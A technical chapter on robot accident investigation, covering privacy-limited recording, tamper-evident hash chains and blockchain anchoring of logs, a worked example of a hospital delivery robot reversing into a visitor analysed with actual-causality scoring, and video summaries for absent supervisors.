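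The simplest way to protect privacy is to record no personal data. *IEEE P7001* describes an imaginary company designing a cleaning robot for hospitals. The robot's recorder logs its main decisions but nothing personal, markings show where the sensors are, and the public can find out what data the robot stores and why. That may be enough for a slow machine with few behaviours. But if a delivery robot is accused of hitting someone, a complete ban on pictures could remove the only evidence of who was there.

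Laser scans are a good compromise between privacy and evidence. A scan at shin height shows legs as small curves and contains no faces, but it can show how close the robot came to someone. It isn't perfectly anonymous, since a hospital could match the time and place with its door records. The robot can also blur faces before it saves a picture. After an ankle collision, investigators mostly need to see the feet, so blurring would lose little, although it could hide whether the visitor was looking at the robot or at a phone.

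Other limits apply to when the camera records and who can see the results. China's industry ministry has proposed an ethics standard for humanoid robots, not yet in force, that would require informed consent, automatic safeguards in private settings, encryption of biometric data such as face scans, and deletion within set time limits, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The consent rule would be hard to apply to passers-by because the camera is already recording when they meet the robot. A switch that turns the camera off near wards and toilets would work without anyone's consent.

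Deletion deadlines conflict with late complaints. A robot that erases its pictures after seven days has none left when a visitor complains three weeks later, but one that keeps them for a year stores pictures of thousands of people who have no complaint. An operator can keep pictures for a short time and other records for longer, and copy the records of the relevant trip to a safe place as soon as anyone complains. It should also accept reports from staff and bystanders on the spot, for example through a phone number on the robot's side, which might bring in a complaint while the pictures still exist.

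### The record of the 02:10 delivery

Suppose the hospital's robot saves the same 15 topics as the robot in the simulated hospital, but keeps only one picture every ten seconds, with faces blurred. Its trip of 15 minutes and 10 seconds would produce about 1.1 GB of data, including 91 pictures. Saving ten pictures per second would add 8.4 GB. If the robot worked 18 hours a day, a 2 TB drive would hold about 26 days of data, just enough to answer a letter that arrives after three weeks. If the hospital erased the pictures after a week, the visitor would still have the laser scans.

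The nurse needs only the estimated position and the behaviour tree status, which should show how the robot spent the eight and a half minutes. Comparing velocity commands with odometry would help the engineer distinguish a worn wheel from a cautious controller. The engineer also needs the planner's settings, which the hospital would have to add to the recording.

The visitor's question is harder. The estimated position would show whether the robot was near the lift at 02:14, and the laser scans might show a pair of legs nearby. A firm knock might appear in the odometry as a momentary dip in speed. But if her ankle was below the scanner and the touch was light, the record could look the same as one from an uneventful trip. The hospital could not use such a record to prove that she was mistaken.

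The investigator should check the clocks before reading these records. Under the 2022 draft, the recorder stores both its own time and the robot's, because the two can differ. If the robot's clock was two minutes fast, the pictures from the alleged collision at 02:14 are marked 02:16.

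## How to show that the record has not been altered

The recording of a disputed trip is normally stored on a computer that belongs to the operator or the maker, and both may have a reason to alter it. If it shows that the robot drove into the visitor by the lift, the hospital may owe her compensation and the maker may have to repair every robot that runs the same software. A contractor who set the planner's weight too low might want to raise it before anyone looks. Even a small edit can help them, such as lowering a few recorded speeds or shifting the timestamps by two minutes.

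White, Caiazza and colleagues (2019) warn in *Black Block Recorder* that a manufacturer with access to the robot after an accident could delete or change parts of the record. *Controlling Robots using Artificial Intelligence and a Consortium Blockchain* (2019) argues for protecting logs because a person could alter them to blame a robot for something it did not do, as a porter might after bumping the visitor with a trolley. Even an honest hospital needs to protect its logs, because otherwise the visitor has little reason to believe a recording that clears the robot.

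The owner of a disk can always change the files on it, but a recorder can make the changes detectable with integrity proofs, which are short codes computed from log entries. If someone changes an entry, the entry no longer matches its code.

### The hash chain in the León system

Fernández-Becerra and colleagues built integrity proofs into the recorder they tested in a simulated hospital. Their system also uses a language model to answer questions about the recording.

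The codes come from SHA-256, a hash function that turns data of any length into 32 bytes. Changing one digit of the data produces a completely different code, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same code. The recorder and the person checking it go through these steps:

1. The recorder picks 32 random bytes and hashes them to get a starting code, h_0. Without this, two trips that began with identical messages would also begin with identical codes, and anyone comparing the published codes could tell.
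2. It joins the starting code to the first message and hashes the two together, then joins the result to the next message, and so on. In symbols, h_i = hash(h_(i−1) followed by message i).
3. It collects the codes into a batch, signs the batch with a private key and sends it to Ethereum, a public blockchain. A blockchain is a list of transactions that many independent computers copy and check. Each block of the list contains a hash of the block before, so changing an old entry means redoing everything after it.
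4. A small program on the blockchain, called a smart contract, stores each code with the number of the block it arrived in. It accepts codes only from the account that owns the contract.
5. An outsider who receives the recording repeats the hashing and looks up the results in the contract, which returns the block number if the code is there.

If someone changes the third message, the third code and every code after it change. The last code alone would reveal the edit, and the earlier ones help to locate it. The outsider needs to know exactly how the codes were computed. The León paper's formula puts the previous code before the message, while its pseudocode puts it after. Either order works, but an outsider who uses the wrong one will conclude that an unaltered recording was altered.

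Publishing the codes is essential because a chain that stays on the hospital's own computer gives almost no protection. Whoever edits a message can quickly recalculate all the later codes. In tests for *Traceable World State* (2026), checking a complete chain of 500 robot log entries took 0.14 seconds.

### What the proofs cost

The León team compared ordinary recording with five ways of choosing which messages to hash in 108 simulated runs. Processor use stayed around 30% on a six-core computer with every method. Memory use differed by no more than 0.5 GB, and the robot sent less than 0.2 MB a second.

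The serious drawback was lost messages. Compared with ordinary recording, the recorder could lose more than 30% of the messages on topics that publish about 100 times a second or more, such as odometry, when it hashed one message in 10. Hashing one in 100 kept the loss below 5%.

The paper gives no figures for financial costs or delay. The team used Ganache, which simulates Ethereum on a local computer, so they paid no real fees.

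Newer measurements allow a rough estimate. Ethereum charges for work in units called gas. Sie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticating IoT Data on Ethereum after Pectra and Fusaka*, studied signed records from cameras on farms and measured 22,780 gas for each hash that a contract stores separately, which is how the León contract stores them. The 15 topics in the simulated hospital produce about 580 messages a second between them. If the recorder hashes one in 50, an hour of recording uses

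580 ÷ 50 × 3,600 × 22,780 ≈ 951 million gas

*Attestream* (2026), a paper on tracking data deliveries, assumes a price of 5 billionths of an ether (Ethereum's currency) per unit of gas and $4,000 per ether. At those prices the hour costs about $19,000. One robot would also take up about 5% of Ethereum's total capacity. Prices vary a lot, but no plausible price makes this affordable for a delivery robot.

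A Merkle tree solves the problem. The recorder hashes its codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single code, the root, remains. Changing any message changes the root. Sie and colleagues found that storing one root costs 45,507 gas, about 91 cents at the same prices, however many records it covers. *Attestream* assumes a gas price a hundred times lower on a rollup, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, so storing the root there would cost about a cent.

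The tree also helps with privacy. To show that a message belongs to a published root, the hospital needs to supply only the codes that were combined with the message's own code on the way up to the root. The 02:10 trip would contain about half a million messages, so 20 codes, or 640 bytes, would be enough. The hospital could give the visitor the laser scan from 02:14 and let her check it without handing over the rest of the night's record.

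The closest figure for delay comes from *RODEO* (2026), in which a robot collected rubbish in a laboratory and earned digital tokens for it. The system took about a minute to validate the proof of each job. That is far too long for a robot to wait before moving, but it is not a problem for an audit that starts days later.

### The gaps between protected messages

The León recorder reduces its workload by hashing only every n-th message of a topic. The other messages are recorded, but they have no hash of their own to show whether they were altered.

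Suppose that the controller sends velocity commands 20 times a second and the recorder hashes one in 50. Protected commands are then 2.5 seconds apart. A movement that lasts two seconds falls entirely between two of them with a probability of

1 − 2 ÷ 2.5 = 20%

In the simulated hospital, the commands came a little more slowly, at 18.15 a second, which raises the chance to 27%. The table uses that command rate.

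| Messages hashed | Time between protected velocity commands | Chance that a two-second movement has none | Messages lost, compared with ordinary recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.6 s | 0% | Can exceed 30% on the busiest topics |
| 1 in 25 | 1.4 s | 0% | Noticeable, mainly above 100 messages a second |
| 1 in 50 | 2.8 s | 27% | Under 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.5 s | 64% | Under 5% |

The setting that loses the fewest messages therefore leaves most short movements without a protected command. Even if a two-second movement does contain one, about 35 other commands can still be edited when one message in 50 is protected. The positions of the protected messages are predictable, so an editor knows which ones to leave alone. Deleting an unprotected message would shift the count and break the chain, but overwriting its contents would not.

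Hiding the movement completely would still be difficult. Odometry arrives about 93 times a second, so even if only one reading in 50 is protected, a two-second movement contains at least three protected readings. But the editor may only want to change who gets the blame. If the commands are changed to zero while the odometry still shows the robot moving, it looks as though someone pushed the robot or a motor failed, and the maker of the navigation software avoids blame.

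One of the León team's five methods reduces this problem by varying the interval between hashes by topic. It hashes one velocity command in 15, or about one every 0.8 seconds, and still loses under 10% of messages. But it hashes only one behaviour tree message in 10, although these messages take up so little space that the recorder could easily hash them all.

White and colleagues had already published a better approach in 2019. Their recorder hashes every message but publishes only some of the codes. Each code depends on all the earlier ones in its topic, so one published code covers every message before it. Publishing less often makes an edit harder to locate, but the edit can still be detected. In their benchmarks, this recorder lost messages at about the same rate as the standard one, and the slowest cryptographic step was signing the transactions. For a small robot with 20 topics, they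 estimated that publishing one code per topic per second would take about 110 kilobits a second, compared with 400 for publishing every code. The León team's heavy losses may therefore come more from how its recorder handles the codes than from hashing itself.

### What a matching proof leaves open

A matching code shows that the data has not changed since someone published the code, but not that the data was correct to begin with. If the robot's clock was two minutes fast, the chain preserves the wrong time. If the scanner swept above the visitor's ankle, the unaltered record will still show an empty corridor.

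Omissions are harder to deal with. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures and hash chains on a log cannot show that the log is complete. If a robot did something that nobody recorded, its log, signatures and codes would be the same as if it had done only what the log contains, so no test of those alone can tell the two cases apart. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the records of AI agents. A hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

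The remedy is a second record that the audited party does not write. In the hospital, this could be the log of the lift or the badge-controlled doors, if a different company runs them. If the lift's log shows the robot entering at 02:13 and the robot's file has no entries between 02:12 and 02:15, the investigator knows something is missing.

Choices made before the trip also create gaps in the record. The León recorder starts and stops on command. It also does not save the planner's settings, so the contractor could correct the weight afterwards and every proof would still match.

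The chain also depends on the honesty of whoever holds the signing key, who could feed the recorder false data during the trip and get valid proofs for it. White and colleagues make this harder by requiring two signatures, one from the robot and one from a recorder running in a protected part of the processor, so forging a new entry requires both keys. This is less reassuring if the same maker supplies the robot and the recorder.

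Publishing the codes quickly also makes forgery harder for a key holder, who can't change the data behind a code unnoticed once it is public. They would have to invent a consistent set of speeds, scans and positions within a few seconds, which is much harder than doing it over a weekend. But a robot that works without Wi-Fi, as Moxi can, may publish nothing until it reconnects, and a sudden power cut could leave the last codes unsent.

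Someone could also present an old recording as a new one. Sie and colleagues worried that farmers' old photographs could be passed off as evidence for a later loan payment. Their contract accepts a record only if its timestamp is later than that of the device's last record. The same check would apply to a hospital that tried to replace the recording of a bad night with an older one of a quiet night.

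### Simpler ways to protect a log

Signing the log takes little computing time. Sie and colleagues measured 0.29 milliseconds for a standard signature on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, a very small computer. A signature exposes changes by anyone who lacks the key, such as a hacker or a visiting technician, but a hospital that holds the key can edit the log and sign it again.

Using a standard signature method is also important. Sie and colleagues found that an earlier scheme, which two of them had helped publish, was insecure because anyone with two signatures from a device could work out its keys and forge more.

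Changing the key as the log grows protects better against a later break-in. The recorder derives a new key after each entry and destroys the old one, so someone who takes over the robot at 03:00 cannot produce valid codes for entries made at 02:14. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces such schemes to Schneier and Kelsey in 1999 and notes that they need careful key management. If the hospital keeps a copy of the first key, it can recreate all the others.

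Write-once storage lets a recorder add data but never overwrite it. White and colleagues judged it too expensive for mobile robots, given how much data they produce. That is a good argument against storing whole recordings this way, but not against storing the codes, since one 32-byte code a second comes to about 2 MB over an 18-hour day. However, the hospital holds the device and could lose or replace it.

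For most operators, the best simple method is to send the codes to someone else. A time-stamping service signs each code together with the time it arrived, and never sees the recording. Sending whole logs means transferring much more data. *Towards explainability in robotics* (Rodríguez-Lera, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2022) compares keeping logs on the robot with sending them to a cloud database, and notes that detailed logging usually slows the robot down. It leaves protection against tampering to later work, and a hospital that controls the cloud database could still alter the logs.

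The third party must have no stake in the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that the proofs in Amazon's cloud logs depend on trust in Amazon, which fails when Amazon is a party to the dispute. A hospital's liability insurer would also be a poor choice, since it may have to pay the visitor.

A dishonest log keeper could also show different versions of the list to different people. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what AI agents do, deals with this by having several independent witnesses sign each published checkpoint before anyone accepts it. This provides much of what a blockchain offers, without fees or a currency.

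### When a blockchain is worth having

A blockchain is useful when the parties cannot agree on who should hold the codes. In a factory with robots from several makers, each maker may suspect the others of shifting the blame, and *Controlling Robots using Artificial Intelligence and a Consortium Blockchain* proposes a chain that all the makers run jointly. A public chain also lets someone with no connection to the hospital, such as the visitor's lawyer, look up a code without asking permission.

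A blockchain makes even more sense when robots exchange something of value. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) describes 12 robots that report observations and hold reputation tokens, which a dishonest robot might try to spend twice. The paper calls a blockchain "not strictly necessary" even there, but a convenient way to order the reports and prevent double spending. It favours running a private chain among the robots and periodically copying only the results to a public one.

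A private blockchain that only the hospital and the robot's maker run gives the visitor little extra assurance that the record is unaltered. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues note that in a closed network, authorised users could change one block and then recalculate the later ones. White and colleagues, who used a restricted chain, accept that trust can weaken when there are few validators or one party dominates them.

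For an ordinary hospital, a time-stamping service is enough. The recorder should hash every message, along with the planner's settings, and send the service a code every few seconds. The hospital could also add one Merkle root a day to a public blockchain for about a dollar, in case the time-stamping company closes or someone questions its independence. If the visitor writes three weeks later, her lawyer can check that the laser scans are the ones the robot saved that night. If the hospital replies that there is no recording, the codes the service received between 02:10 and 02:25 show that there was one.

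## Working out what happened and what caused it

If the codes match, the hospital's investigator can trust that nobody has edited the recording of the 02:10 trip, and can start to work out what the robot did and why. Investigators of air and hospital accidents ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent a repeat. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues argue in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) that robot accidents need the same treatment. Air and hospital investigators usually keep this work separate from any inquiry into blame, so that staff feel able to speak openly.

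### Clocks, timeline and replay

The investigator first has to align the robot's clock with the hospital's. Suppose the recording shows the robot passing a badge-controlled door at 02:13:00, while the door's log shows 02:11:00. If another door near the end of the trip gives the same gap, the robot's clock was two minutes fast throughout the trip, and the investigator subtracts two minutes from every entry. If the gap grew between the two doors, the clock was drifting, and the correction has to increase over the trip.

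Skipping this step would be unfair to the visitor, who says the robot struck her at about 02:14. The entry marked 02:14 in the uncorrected recording belongs to 02:12, when the robot was driving forwards along an empty corridor 72 m from the pharmacy, so the hospital could easily conclude that she had made the story up.

With the clocks aligned, entries from different topics fit on one timeline. The invented case continues like this:

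| Time | Data | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:00 | Estimated position | The robot leaves the pharmacy |
| 02:13:40 | Laser scans, planned path | A large object blocks the corridor by the lift, 132 m along the route |
| 02:13:42 | Behaviour tree status | The robot clears its costmaps, but still finds no route |
| 02:13:48 | Behaviour tree status, odometry | It makes a quarter turn, turns back and still finds no route |
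| 02:13:56 | Behaviour tree status | It waits five seconds and still finds no route |
| 02:14:06 | Velocity commands | It backs up at 0.15 m/s for 2 seconds, or 0.30 m |
| 02:14:07 | Odometry | Its speed dips for a moment, although the command has not changed |
| 02:14:10 | Laser scans | A pair of legs moves past the robot from behind |
| 02:14:15 | Behaviour tree status | It reaches its limit on retries and stands still |
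| 02:22:10 | Laser scans | The object has gone and the robot drives on |
| 02:25:10 | Estimated position | The robot arrives |

A camera picture shows that the object was a parked bed, which answers the nurse's question. Driving 132 m at 0.6 m/s takes 220 seconds, so the robot was on time when it reached the bed. It then lost 510 seconds there, which is the whole delay of eight and a half minutes. The engineer will also notice that Nav2 backs up 15 cm by default, so if this robot runs Nav2, somebody had doubled the distance.

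The investigator can also replay the recording through a copy of the robot's software. If the copy makes the same decisions at the same moments, the investigator probably has the right software version and settings. If it doesn't, something that influenced the robot is missing from the recording, such as a planner setting or a period when the processor was overloaded. Replay also makes the data easier to read. Winfield and colleagues report that the volunteers who investigated the staged exoskeleton accident found the recorder's numbers hard to interpret and wanted a tool that could plot trends or play the data back.

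Replay works less well for "what if" questions. The saved readings show the corridor from the places where the robot actually was. If the investigator changes a setting and the copy decides to turn left, the next reading still comes from a robot that went straight on. So replay can test a single decision, but working out what would have happened afterwards requires a simulator, and the answer depends on how accurately it models the corridor.

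### Comparing the record with witnesses

Witnesses mix what they saw with what they think must have happened. In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) held online role-play interviews about a person harmed near a robot that may have malfunctioned, and encouraged people to offer both observations and speculation. An investigator can use both but should note which is which. Winfield and colleagues warn that testimony can be unreliable, and want forensic evidence to support any causal claim based on it.

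It also matters whether the investigator reads the log before or after the interviews. In the exoskeleton trial, the investigators interviewed everyone first and later regretted it, because the data would have helped them ask more pointed questions. But they also saw a risk in starting with the data, since a log can be persuasive even when it is incomplete.

A sensible compromise is to write down each witness's own account, then read the log, then go back to the witness with questions. This order matters in the visitor's case. She says the robot came at her backwards. If nobody had shown her the log, that is good evidence, because the robot reversed for only two seconds of a 15-minute trip and she places it in the right spot, within seconds of the right moment. The dip in speed and the legs in the scan also support her account. A wheel catching on the metal strip by the lift door could also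 cause a dip, so the investigator should check whether one appears there on other nights. If not, contact is by far the most likely explanation, and the rest of the example assumes that it happened.

### The RoboTIPS staged accidents

The team behind the ethical black box has tried out this kind of investigation on accidents it staged, as part of a research project called RoboTIPS. In the care-robot scenario, an elderly woman falls in her kitchen, and her robot wanders around the flat instead of calling for help. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes the planned procedure. Volunteers playing the neighbour and the paramedic would come upon the scene without knowing what had happened, and give written testimony. Outside investigators would then have a day with the testimony and the recorder's data to report what had happened and why.

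In the April 2022 pilot, colleagues from the Bristol laboratory played the parts alongside a wheeled humanoid robot called Pepper. Two colleagues from Oxford investigated, and Winfield writes on his blog that they correctly deduced the robot's role from the recorder's data and some not entirely reliable witnesses. He held back the details so that later volunteers could not read the answer. According to RoboTIPS (2025), two other investigators, an accident expert and a robot safety expert, also got it right in the full run that July. But the project's list of papers, *publications and useful links*, includes no full report of the care-robot trial, so outsiders cannot easily judge how difficult the puzzle was.

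In June 2023 the team turned to psychological harm, with a scenario about a girl who becomes dependent on a toy robot dog and is distressed when its behaviour changes. The scenario included a software virus. For ethical reasons the team staged only the investigation, in which investigators used testimony and the recorder's data to find the cause of the dog's misbehaviour.

In the exoskeleton trial of February 2024, the investigators could explain the power failure but not the alleged push. They suggested that the recorder should save a regular "heartbeat", an entry showing that the robot is switched on and working, so that investigators could tell whether a row of zeros came from a dead robot or a faulty recorder.

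These trials are encouraging, but they are weak evidence for the recorder itself, because the team wrote the scenarios and judged the answers, and no second group investigated the same accident without the recorder's data. The unanswered question about the push is the one closest to the visitor's complaint, since both depend on whether one party touched another. An early version of the care-robot scenario would have tested this with a robot, because doctors found bruises on the woman's legs that fitted a collision. Winfield's later description leaves out the bruises.

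### What would have happened otherwise

A timeline shows the order of events but not which of them mattered. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) describes Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder" of causal reasoning, whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining, in that order. The timeline reaches only the first rung, seeing that the robot met a bed and then reversed. To claim that the bed caused the contact, the investigator has to imagine the same trip without the bed.

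One event is a but-for cause of another if both happened and the later one would not have happened without the earlier one. Winfield and colleagues propose investigating accidents with why-because analysis, which Peter Ladkin and others developed for complex systems. Investigators list the facts, including things that should have happened but didn't. They then draw a graph backwards from the accident, using the but-for test to check each link.

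Winfield and colleagues work through the care-robot scenario on paper and find two accidents, the woman's fall and the failure to raise an alarm. She fell after climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard, so the robot did not cause the fall. The alarm failed because the robot kept losing its connection to the hub linking the devices in her home. Repeated cleaning with disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's own sensors too, and she had forgotten to wear her alarm bracelet.

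The bracelet also sent its signal through the hub, so wearing it would have made no difference while the connection was down. Forgetting it therefore fails the but-for test. The investigators still recommend that the robot remind her to wear it, which makes sense because the connection may be working the next time she falls.

The but-for test fails when more than one event would have been enough to produce the outcome. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard examples. Two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. Neither match passes the test, because the other would have burned the forest anyway. This is called over-determination. In pre-emption, one cause takes effect before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first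 and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so her throw fails the test even though it was the cause.

### Actual causality and the degree of responsibility

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the theory of actual causality to deal with such cases. It concerns the causes of one particular past event, unlike the statistical kind of causality that predicts what usually happens. The investigator first writes down a model, which is a list of variables and rules for how some of them depend on others. A candidate cause is a set of one or more variables with the values they actually had. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, set out a simplified form of the conditions that it must meet:

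1. The candidate and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. Changing the values of all the variables in the candidate, and leaving the others alone, would have prevented the outcome.
3. The candidate contains nothing unnecessary, meaning that no smaller part of it also meets condition 2.

For the forest fire, the two matches together are an actual cause, and each match is part of it. Halpern's full definition also handles pre-emption, by letting the investigator hold some other facts as they really were while changing the candidate cause. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If that fact stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause.

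The degree of responsibility puts a number on each variable's part in the outcome. It is

1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the fewest other changes needed before this variable becomes decisive. A but-for cause needs no other changes, so k is 0 and it scores 1. For each arsonist, somebody would first have to take away the other match, so k is 1 and the score is 1/2. This is the same as dividing 1 by the size of the smallest actual cause that includes the variable. A variable that belongs to no actual cause scores 0.

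### What caused the contact by the lift

The investigator finds two faults. The robot had no rear sensor, so it could not detect anyone behind it. The operator, which here is the hospital, had also switched off the automatic stop, the function that halts the robot when a sensor detects a person too close. Either fault alone was enough for contact once the robot reversed towards the visitor. In the model, the rule is

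contact = bed in the way AND (no rear sensor OR automatic stop off)

and the investigator can test each change in turn:

| Change | Does the robot still touch her? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | This is what happened |
| Take away the bed | No | The robot drives on and never backs up |
| Fit a rear sensor | Yes | The sensor detects her, but the stop is off |
| Switch on the automatic stop | Yes | Nothing detects her, so the stop doesn't trigger |
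| Fit the sensor and switch on the stop | No | The robot detects her and halts |

The bed is an actual cause on its own, so it scores 1. The missing sensor and the disabled stop are an actual cause only together, so each scores 1/2. The bed and the missing sensor together meet condition 2 but not condition 3, because removing the bed alone is enough.

Under the but-for test, neither fault would have counted as a cause. The hospital could truthfully argue that the disabled stop made no difference because the robot had no rear sensor, and the maker could truthfully argue that a sensor would have been useless with the stop switched off. Actual causality avoids this result. From the scores, an engineer can also see that repairing only one of the faults would not have protected the visitor.

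### Searching for causes by computer

An investigator can check three variables by hand, but a driverless car may pass a dozen objects before it crashes, and any combination of them might have caused the crash. Elimelech and colleagues, at King's College London and Rice University, studied this problem with a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track full of round obstacles. For each crash, they looked for the smallest set of obstacles that would cause the same crash with the others removed, which they call a sufficient explanation.

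To give sensible answers, the search has to keep the shape of the track fixed and use only obstacles that the car's laser scanner detected before the crash. The obstacles in the explanation must also lead to the same crash. In one example, the researchers removed an obstacle and the car still crashed, but into something else, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original crash.

The obvious method is to try every subset. But 10 obstacles have 1,024 subsets, each of which needs its own simulation, and every extra obstacle doubles the number. The researchers' faster method uses the degree of responsibility as a guide:

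1. Remove random groups of obstacles, a few hundred times, and simulate each run.
2. Keep the groups whose removal changed the outcome, and discard any that contain a smaller such group.
3. Score each obstacle as 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that it belongs to.
4. Starting from an empty track, put the obstacles back in order of score until the original crash happens again.
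5. Try every subset of those obstacles, in case fewer would do.

The guided search was tested on 32 crashes, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles. With 15 obstacles, trying every subset took a median of 1,152 simulations, while the guided search took 399 if it began with 200 random runs, and it always found an explanation of the smallest possible size. With only 100 random runs it took 1,261, more than trying every subset, because a poor ranking left too many subsets for the last step. Skipping the last step cut the total to 109, but the explanations then had a median of 9.5 obstacles when three would have been enough. For crashes with six obstacles, trying every subset took the fewest simulations, at 64.

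The method assumes that the same obstacles always produce the same run, but in a real corridor a person may step aside one time and not the next. An investigator would have to repeat each test many times and report how often contact happened.

The scores can also fail to separate the candidates. Yaacov and colleagues, from the same group, show a crash in which removing any one of five obstacles would have saved the car, so all five score 1, although three of them were enough to cause it. Their newer method moves obstacles as well as removing them, and scores each as

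1 ÷ (1 + d)

where d is the size of the smallest change involving that obstacle that would have avoided the crash. The three obstacles then score 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55, and the other two 0.38 and 0.36. On tracks with 10 to 14 obstacles in two driving simulators, the new scores consistently led to an explanation in fewer simulations than the old ones.

This would be useful for the bed, because it matters whether the porter needed to park it 10 cm further over or in another corridor. It is less useful for comparing the bed with the automatic stop. Someone would have to decide how many centimetres of moving the bed are equivalent to flipping a switch, and the ranking would depend on that decision.

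### Asking a behaviour tree "why A and not B?"

The neural network that steers the simulated car is a black box, so researchers can only change the car's surroundings and watch. A behaviour tree has explicit rules, so researchers can question the robot's decisions directly. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents a program that answers questions of the form "Why A and not B?". In the main example, a robot runs memory exercises, and a caregiver asks why it ended the task instead of repeating the sequence. The program answers that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower.

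To do this, the program needs a record of every change in the robot's variables and of whether each step of the tree succeeded, failed or was still running. It builds a causal model from the tree, since the order of the steps determines which ones can affect which. A developer adds what each step reads and can change. The program then goes back to the moment in question and tries other values for everything that could have influenced the decision. If a change turns A into B, the original value was a reason for A. The program tries pairs of changes only if no single change works.

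The order matters because the number of combinations grows quickly. With 50 variables and four alternative values for each, there are 200 single changes to try, 19,600 pairs and about 1.25 million triples.

If someone asked why the 02:10 robot backed up instead of driving on, such a program could answer that the robot had no route past the bed and would have driven on if it had one. The person could then ask why there was no route, and follow the reasons back to earlier passes through the tree. But the program could not explain the contact, because nothing in this robot's tree represents what is behind the robot. If the developer's list leaves out something that a step reads, the program will also never name it as a reason.

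Both kinds of search would need care even with the full model of the collision. Love and colleagues' program stops at the smallest number of changes that works, so it would report the bed without testing the two faults together. Elimelech and colleagues' method would find that the bed plus one fault is enough for contact, and might report only that combination, leaving out the other fault. An investigator using either should therefore ask for every minimal answer, not just the first. Yaacov and colleagues computed all the explanations for each of their crashes, to test how early their ranking listed the obstacles involved.

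### Why a high score does not mean more blame

The bed scores 1 only because the robot would not have reversed without it. This does not make the porter who parked the bed twice as guilty as whoever disabled the automatic stop, because beds are common in hospital corridors and the robot's builders and operator had to expect them.

The visitor would score 1 if the model included her position, because she would have been safe a metre further away. The reversing distance would also score 1 if included. The robot's speed dipped about 1.3 seconds into the reverse, when it had moved 20 cm, so at the default of 15 cm it would have stopped just short of her. Whoever builds the model decides which of these variables to include. Combining the two faults into a single variable, "no working protection at the rear", would also raise their score from 1/2 to 1, though the accident is the same.

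The score for each fault even falls as the number of faults grows. If the stop's connection to the wheels had also been broken, there would have been three faults, any one of them enough for contact, and each would get a score of 1/3. With ten such faults, each would get 1/10. So a hospital that neglected everything would get a lower score for each failure than one that made a single mistake.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, who proposed the degree of responsibility in 2004, defined blame separately, as the responsibility a person could have expected to bear given what they knew beforehand. The porter could not have known that the robot was unable to sense what was behind it when reversing. Whoever switched off the automatic stop knew what it was for, and if they believed that the robot had a rear sensor, they should have expected that decision alone to be enough to hurt someone.

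## Summarising hours of work for a supervisor who was away

The investigator of the 02:10 delivery knew to look at the lift because the visitor had complained, but on most mornings nobody has. A supervisor who starts at seven may have several robots to check, and a robot that works 18 hours a day takes 6,480 pictures even at one every ten seconds. The supervisor will want a summary, and will probably never see anything the summary leaves out.

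### From 40 minutes of video to four pictures

Katuwandeniya, Tian and Kulić (2024), in *What did the Robot do in my Absence?*, built a system that shortens a robot's video for someone who was not watching. It produces a storyboard (a few still pictures with their times), a short video or a written text. It can do this unprompted or in answer to a typed query, such as "blue barrel". Either way, the software goes through four steps:

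1. Preprocess: it cuts the video into single pictures, called frames, or into short clips.
2. Embed: a trained model turns each frame or clip into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Similar scenes get similar lists.
3. Score for relevance: it gives each frame or clip a number for how much it matters.
4. Select: it keeps the best ones and puts them in time order.

For an unprompted summary, a model scores all 36,000 frames of a 40-minute video. It was trained on summaries that people had made of other videos, two to ten minutes long. The storyboard has 24 high-scoring frames, and the software skips any frame that looks too much like one it has already picked. For the short video, it splits the recording where the scene changes and picks the set of segments with the highest total score that fits into 15% of the original length, or six minutes. VideoChat2, a language model that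 can process video, then writes about six sentences from at most 100 frames of the short video.

A query needs a model that can compare words with pictures. LanguageBind turns both into lists of 768 numbers, so that the list for "blue barrel" resembles the list for a picture of one. The score is the dot product of the two lists, where q is the query and v is the frame or clip:

score = q_1 × v_1 + q_2 × v_2 + … + q_768 × v_768

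The storyboard has four frames, chosen from frames sampled once per second of video. The short video joins the six best eight-second clips, and VideoChat2 uses those 48 seconds to answer the query in about one sentence. Each step discards material that later steps cannot recover, so the written answer is the furthest removed from the original footage.

### How well people did with the summaries

The study had thirty participants and used videos from the front cameras of two search robots, one of them four-legged, exploring tunnels and other underground spaces. Half the participants got unprompted summaries and half could type queries. Each person did four tasks, each with a 40-minute video and six multiple-choice questions. Three questions were about whether certain objects appeared and how many there were, and three were about events, such as which way the robot went.

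In the control task, participants had only the raw video, which they could play at up to eight times normal speed. In the other three, they had a storyboard, a short video or a text, along with the raw video at normal speed. "Not sure" counted as a wrong answer.

The team fitted a logistic regression, a standard way to model answers that are either right or wrong. Its coefficients add up to a number x, and the chance of a right answer is

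1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

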